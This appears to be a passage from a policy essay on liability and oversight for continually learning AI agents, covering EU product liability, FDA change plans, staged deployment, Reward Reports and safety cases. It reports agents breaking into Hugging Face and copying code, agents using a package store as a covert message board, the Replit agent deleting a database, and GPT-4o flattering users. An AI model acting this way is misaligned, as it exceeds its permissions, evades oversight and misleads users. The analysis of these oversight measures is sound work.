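Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, agrees that control is the crucial condition, because a manufacturer that still controls a product can correct what it has learned. He also argues that the provision on learning should apply only to generative AI, which he describes as AI that keeps learning from its environment. This confuses generating content with continuing to learn. Most language-model agents generate text with frozen weights, while a smart thermostat can learn continually without generating anything. The directive's wording, which covers "any ability to continue to learn", fits the technology better.

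Time limits are harder to apply to a product that changes. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, and according to the recitals, continuous learning can count as one. If a product sold in 2027 changed substantially in 2031, people could bring claims about the changed product until 2041.

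But a learning agent rarely changes on a single date. If it writes a note after every task, it may become a different product over thousands of small steps. Unless other safety law sets a threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A manufacturer whose risk assessment foresaw the change could therefore argue that the original ten-year limit still applies. Izquierdo Grau reports that legislators did not adopt the European Law Institute's proposal to exempt harm from machine learning from the limit. He also concedes that ten years may be enough, since most products become obsolete sooner.

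Another defence lets manufacturers escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. This is in tension with liability for unexpected behaviour, because a company could argue that no test would have revealed what its agent would learn. An injured person could reply that the company had years of records from the agent in use, and that researchers had already published the general mechanism. National governments may keep or introduce rules that remove this defence, within limits.

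Harm from a sequence of decisions is hard to prove because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of steps before the damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can contest either presumption. According to the recitals, a court should also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires. This gives manufacturers a reason to record what their agents do, and the records also help engineers find the step where something went wrong.

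The directive would leave many of the harms in the recent cases uncompensated. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use, so Lemkin could not have claimed for a business database. It does not cover purely economic losses, so German motorists could not use it to recover what they overpaid. Whether it covers chatbot advice is disputed. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software counts as a product even when a company supplies it as an online service. But Izquierdo Grau notes that information does not count as a product, and it is unclear whether a flattering answer would be treated as software or as information.

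Member states also have to write a directive into national law. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted its legislation by June 2026, and about a third of member states had published drafts, which differed in places. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published Irish draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Jones Day adds that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules, so a frequently updated agent may not stay under the old ones for long.

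Some countries are going further or acting separately. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree Italy adopted in September 2026 makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards from a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or safety. The UK Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, which is still only a proposal.

All these liability rules apply after the damage has happened, so they cannot undo an irreversible error. The prospect of paying damages still gives a company a reason to prevent one, but that incentive is weakest for disasters so large that the company could not pay.

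### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review plans for learned changes to medical devices before those changes reach patients. Under its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can submit a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

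These plans address weak testing, since each new version must pass tests that follow a method the regulator has seen. They suit devices that the manufacturer updates at intervals, and any change must keep the device within its intended use. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had authorised no adaptive device by November 2024, although it had accepted change plans for other AI devices.

A plan could still allow errors to accumulate if it compared each version only with the one before. Suppose a device detects 95% of cases of a disease, and the plan accepts any update that lowers this rate by no more than 1 percentage point. After ten such updates the device could detect only 85% of cases, although every update passed. Comparing each version with the original as well would prevent this.

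A plan for testing a device that guides treatment, such as the tumour model described by van Amsterdam and colleagues, would need to measure survival instead of accuracy, preferably by comparing patients whose doctors used the device with patients whose doctors did not.

### Precautions during deployment

When testing is weak, developers can release an agent in stages, which lets them see it in real use before most people depend on it. The number of uses without a disaster can guide the size of the next stage. After $n$ such uses, the risk per use could still be about $3/n$. At that risk, a next stage of $2n$ uses would lead to about six disasters, and one of $10n$ uses would lead to about 30. Small stages limit the damage, but they are not enough when even one disaster is unacceptable.

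A stage also has to last long enough for slow effects like Pandora's to appear. Developers can keep releasing improvements quickly while leaving a small group of users on an older version for comparison.

Requiring a reviewer's approval before irreversible actions is the practical counterpart of the mentor theorems. Even a reviewer who stops only nine out of ten catastrophic actions reduces a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step to 1 in 10,000, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe over 1,000 steps from 63% to about 9.5%. But if an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and needs approval for 1% of them, the reviewer will get 100 requests daily and may soon approve them without reading them.

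Always requiring approval for a short list of actions, such as payments, deletions and publication, is therefore better than having the agent ask questions constantly. Software outside the model should enforce this requirement, because an agent can lose an instruction that exists only as text in its history, as Yue's did. The agent also should not decide alone which actions are reversible, since the Replit agent misjudged this after it had acted.

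Limited permissions also protect against irreversible errors, and they don't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment. But it is hard to know everything a permission allows, as OpenAI found when agents used its package store as a message board. Restrictions also make an agent less useful, so developers come under pressure to relax them after a few months without incident.

Rollback stops errors from accumulating if the developer restores everything that carried them forward, including the model, the agent's memory and any files or access keys the agent left elsewhere, like the keys in OpenAI's package store. Developers can save dated copies of an agent's memory and practise restoring them before they need to. Tested backups also make actions easier to undo, which weakens the case for waiting before acting.

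To detect influence on people, a company needs a control group that keeps the old treatment for months or years. Later giving both groups the same treatment, as Google has done, can show whether the users themselves have changed. To study how a whole market reacts, a company or regulator could instead introduce the system in randomly chosen towns, but the results will be less precise because there are far fewer towns than users.

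The company also has to measure what happens to people, not just whether the system's predictions come true or users click. It should keep at least one of these measures out of training, which OpenAI did not do with the user approval it relied on for GPT-4o.

### Reward Reports and safety cases

Someone has to write these decisions down, or the next team will not know why a limit exists. The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues proposes a document called a Reward Report. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Gilbert and several of the same researchers, sets out its contents. A Reward Report describes what a system is optimising, and the system's owners revise the report as the system and its surroundings change, whereas most documentation for AI models describes a model or dataset at one moment.

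It has six parts. The first gives basic details of the system and its owner. The second explains the goal, the measures of performance and the known ways the system fails. The third covers the institutions involved, including who the system affects and how they can object. The fourth is technical and describes the reward, the environment, what the sensors record and where the data go. The fifth explains how the developers tested the system and why those tests should be valid in use. The last sets a date for the next review, lists events that would trigger an earlier one, and keeps a log of changes.

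For the GPT-4o update, such a report would have recorded that users' ratings had become part of the reward. It should also have listed flattery as a likely failure and included a measure to monitor it. The white paper is mainly about influence that designers left out of the problem, and writing down the boundary between the system and its surroundings makes such omissions easier to see. But a report can't reveal a risk that nobody thought of, and a company can complete every section without changing its plans.

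The published examples of Reward Reports cover Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the game-playing program MuZero, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The researchers wrote these examples as illustrations, so they do not show that companies find the format useful. Reward Reports have not become standard practice. Large AI companies more often publish system cards, which mainly describe a model at its release.

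Reward Reports concern systems in use, but the Hugging Face break-in began with behaviour that OpenAI traced to training. OpenAI has since called for safety cases before training runs continue. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The main change is that a run would stop unless someone could justify continuing it, whereas in June OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert.

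A convincing safety case for a training run would need to explain why the agents could not reach outside systems, how the developers would notice if they did, and whether any task rewarded getting around a restriction. The model's good behavior so far would not be enough. The case could also set limits in advance, such as stopping the run if agents find an unknown way to communicate. Such a case would address both irreversibility and weak testing. But a company that writes and judges its own case has a strong reason to find it convincing, and a call for safety cases does not bind anyone. Independent reviewers with the power to stop a run would make the commitment much more credible.

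### Proposals for more capable agents

Cohen and colleagues (2024) doubt that any safety case could be good enough for some agents. They would prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners, because such agents might behave well in every test and still make irreversible errors. A prohibition has the advantage of not relying on anyone to notice the danger in time.

Such a law would need a way to recognise the agents it prohibits. If capable agents can hide what they would do, regulators can't rely on ability tests alone and would have to use rougher signs, such as the resources used in training. An agent's design doesn't always show whether it plans for the long term either. In Krueger's experiments, selection among short-sighted learners produced behaviour that brought rewards later. A company can also take a language model that nobody trained for distant rewards,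 give it a memory, and run it for months towards one goal. A prohibition broad enough to cover these systems might also cover a great deal of harmless software.

Osogami (2025) would regulate agents by how autonomously they operate. He argues that rules based on training compute miss agents whose abilities come largely from computation during use. The time an agent spends acting without a person is also a relevant measure because a longer run gives errors more time to accumulate and spread, and because regulators can observe actions more easily than intentions.

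However, the length of a run is a poor predictor of how much harm it can do. A thermostat may act for years without supervision, while an agent with the wrong permissions can delete a database in one command. Companies could also satisfy a limit on autonomous steps by paying someone to click "approve" at regular intervals. The limit would work better if it gave more weight to actions that are hard to reverse, but regulators would then have to judge reversibility, and a simple count was meant to avoid such judgments.

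Bengio and colleagues (2025) would rather avoid giving AI systems agency where possible. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions, with estimates of its own uncertainty, instead of acting to achieve goals. It could help researchers directly or check other agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. This would reduce the danger of irreversible plans. As a checker, it resembles a mentor that can answer at machine speed.

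But a system that only predicts can influence the world once people act on its answers, as the bank's forecasts did. If a company asks a Scientist AI what to do, follows the answer, and asks again, the company and the model together form a sequential decision maker. This is probably still safer than a capable agent with its own goals, because a person can refuse any step. Competition may gradually lead companies to remove that person, though, since an agent that acts immediately will often be cheaper and faster.

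In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, rather than mainly from human text. They acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer opportunities to intervene and might be harder to interpret, but they also expect safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could adapt when equipment breaks or circumstances change, and it could notice that people are unhappy and change its behaviour. Developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward, using signs of human concern. The time that real experiments take would also slow progress.

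The first benefit is real, and a frozen robotic arm lacks it when someone moves the object it is supposed to pick up. The argument about human concern is weaker, because correcting a reward by trial and error requires mistakes that people survive and notice, and because an agent can influence the signal it learns from. A reward based on satisfaction would count Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories as an improvement, so learning from experience could make that error permanent even while repairing others.

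Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think that the most dangerous uses of AI will arrive slowly enough for society to adapt. Organisations are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, and they learn from small failures along the way. Waymo's expansion from quiet suburbs to freeways is an example of this gradual adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend that governments prepare for many possible harms by improving defences, monitoring and the ability to recover, instead of trying to prevent one predicted catastrophe. This resilience helps against accumulating errors and bad tests because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the exact fault.

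Slow adoption protects people only from systems that must be adopted before they can do harm. Agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, though it had not chosen to use them. The company's response shows that resilience can limit the damage, but it could not take back the private code the agents had already copied.
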